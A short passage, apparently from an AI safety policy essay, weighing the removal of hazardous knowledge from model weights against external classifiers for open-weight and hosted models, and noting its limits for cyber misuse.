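The value of separation therefore depends heavily on who holds the weights. A company that publishes its weights cannot rely on classifiers that run outside the network, so removing hazardous facts is one of the few protections that can last. For a hosted model, classifiers can deal with hazardous text in the prompt, and separation provides a second barrier if the safeguards fail.

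In either case, separation does less to prevent misuse of cyber skills, because a model that can repair code can probably also find flaws in it. Access control can depend on who is asking and which system they want to test, information that the weights do not contain.
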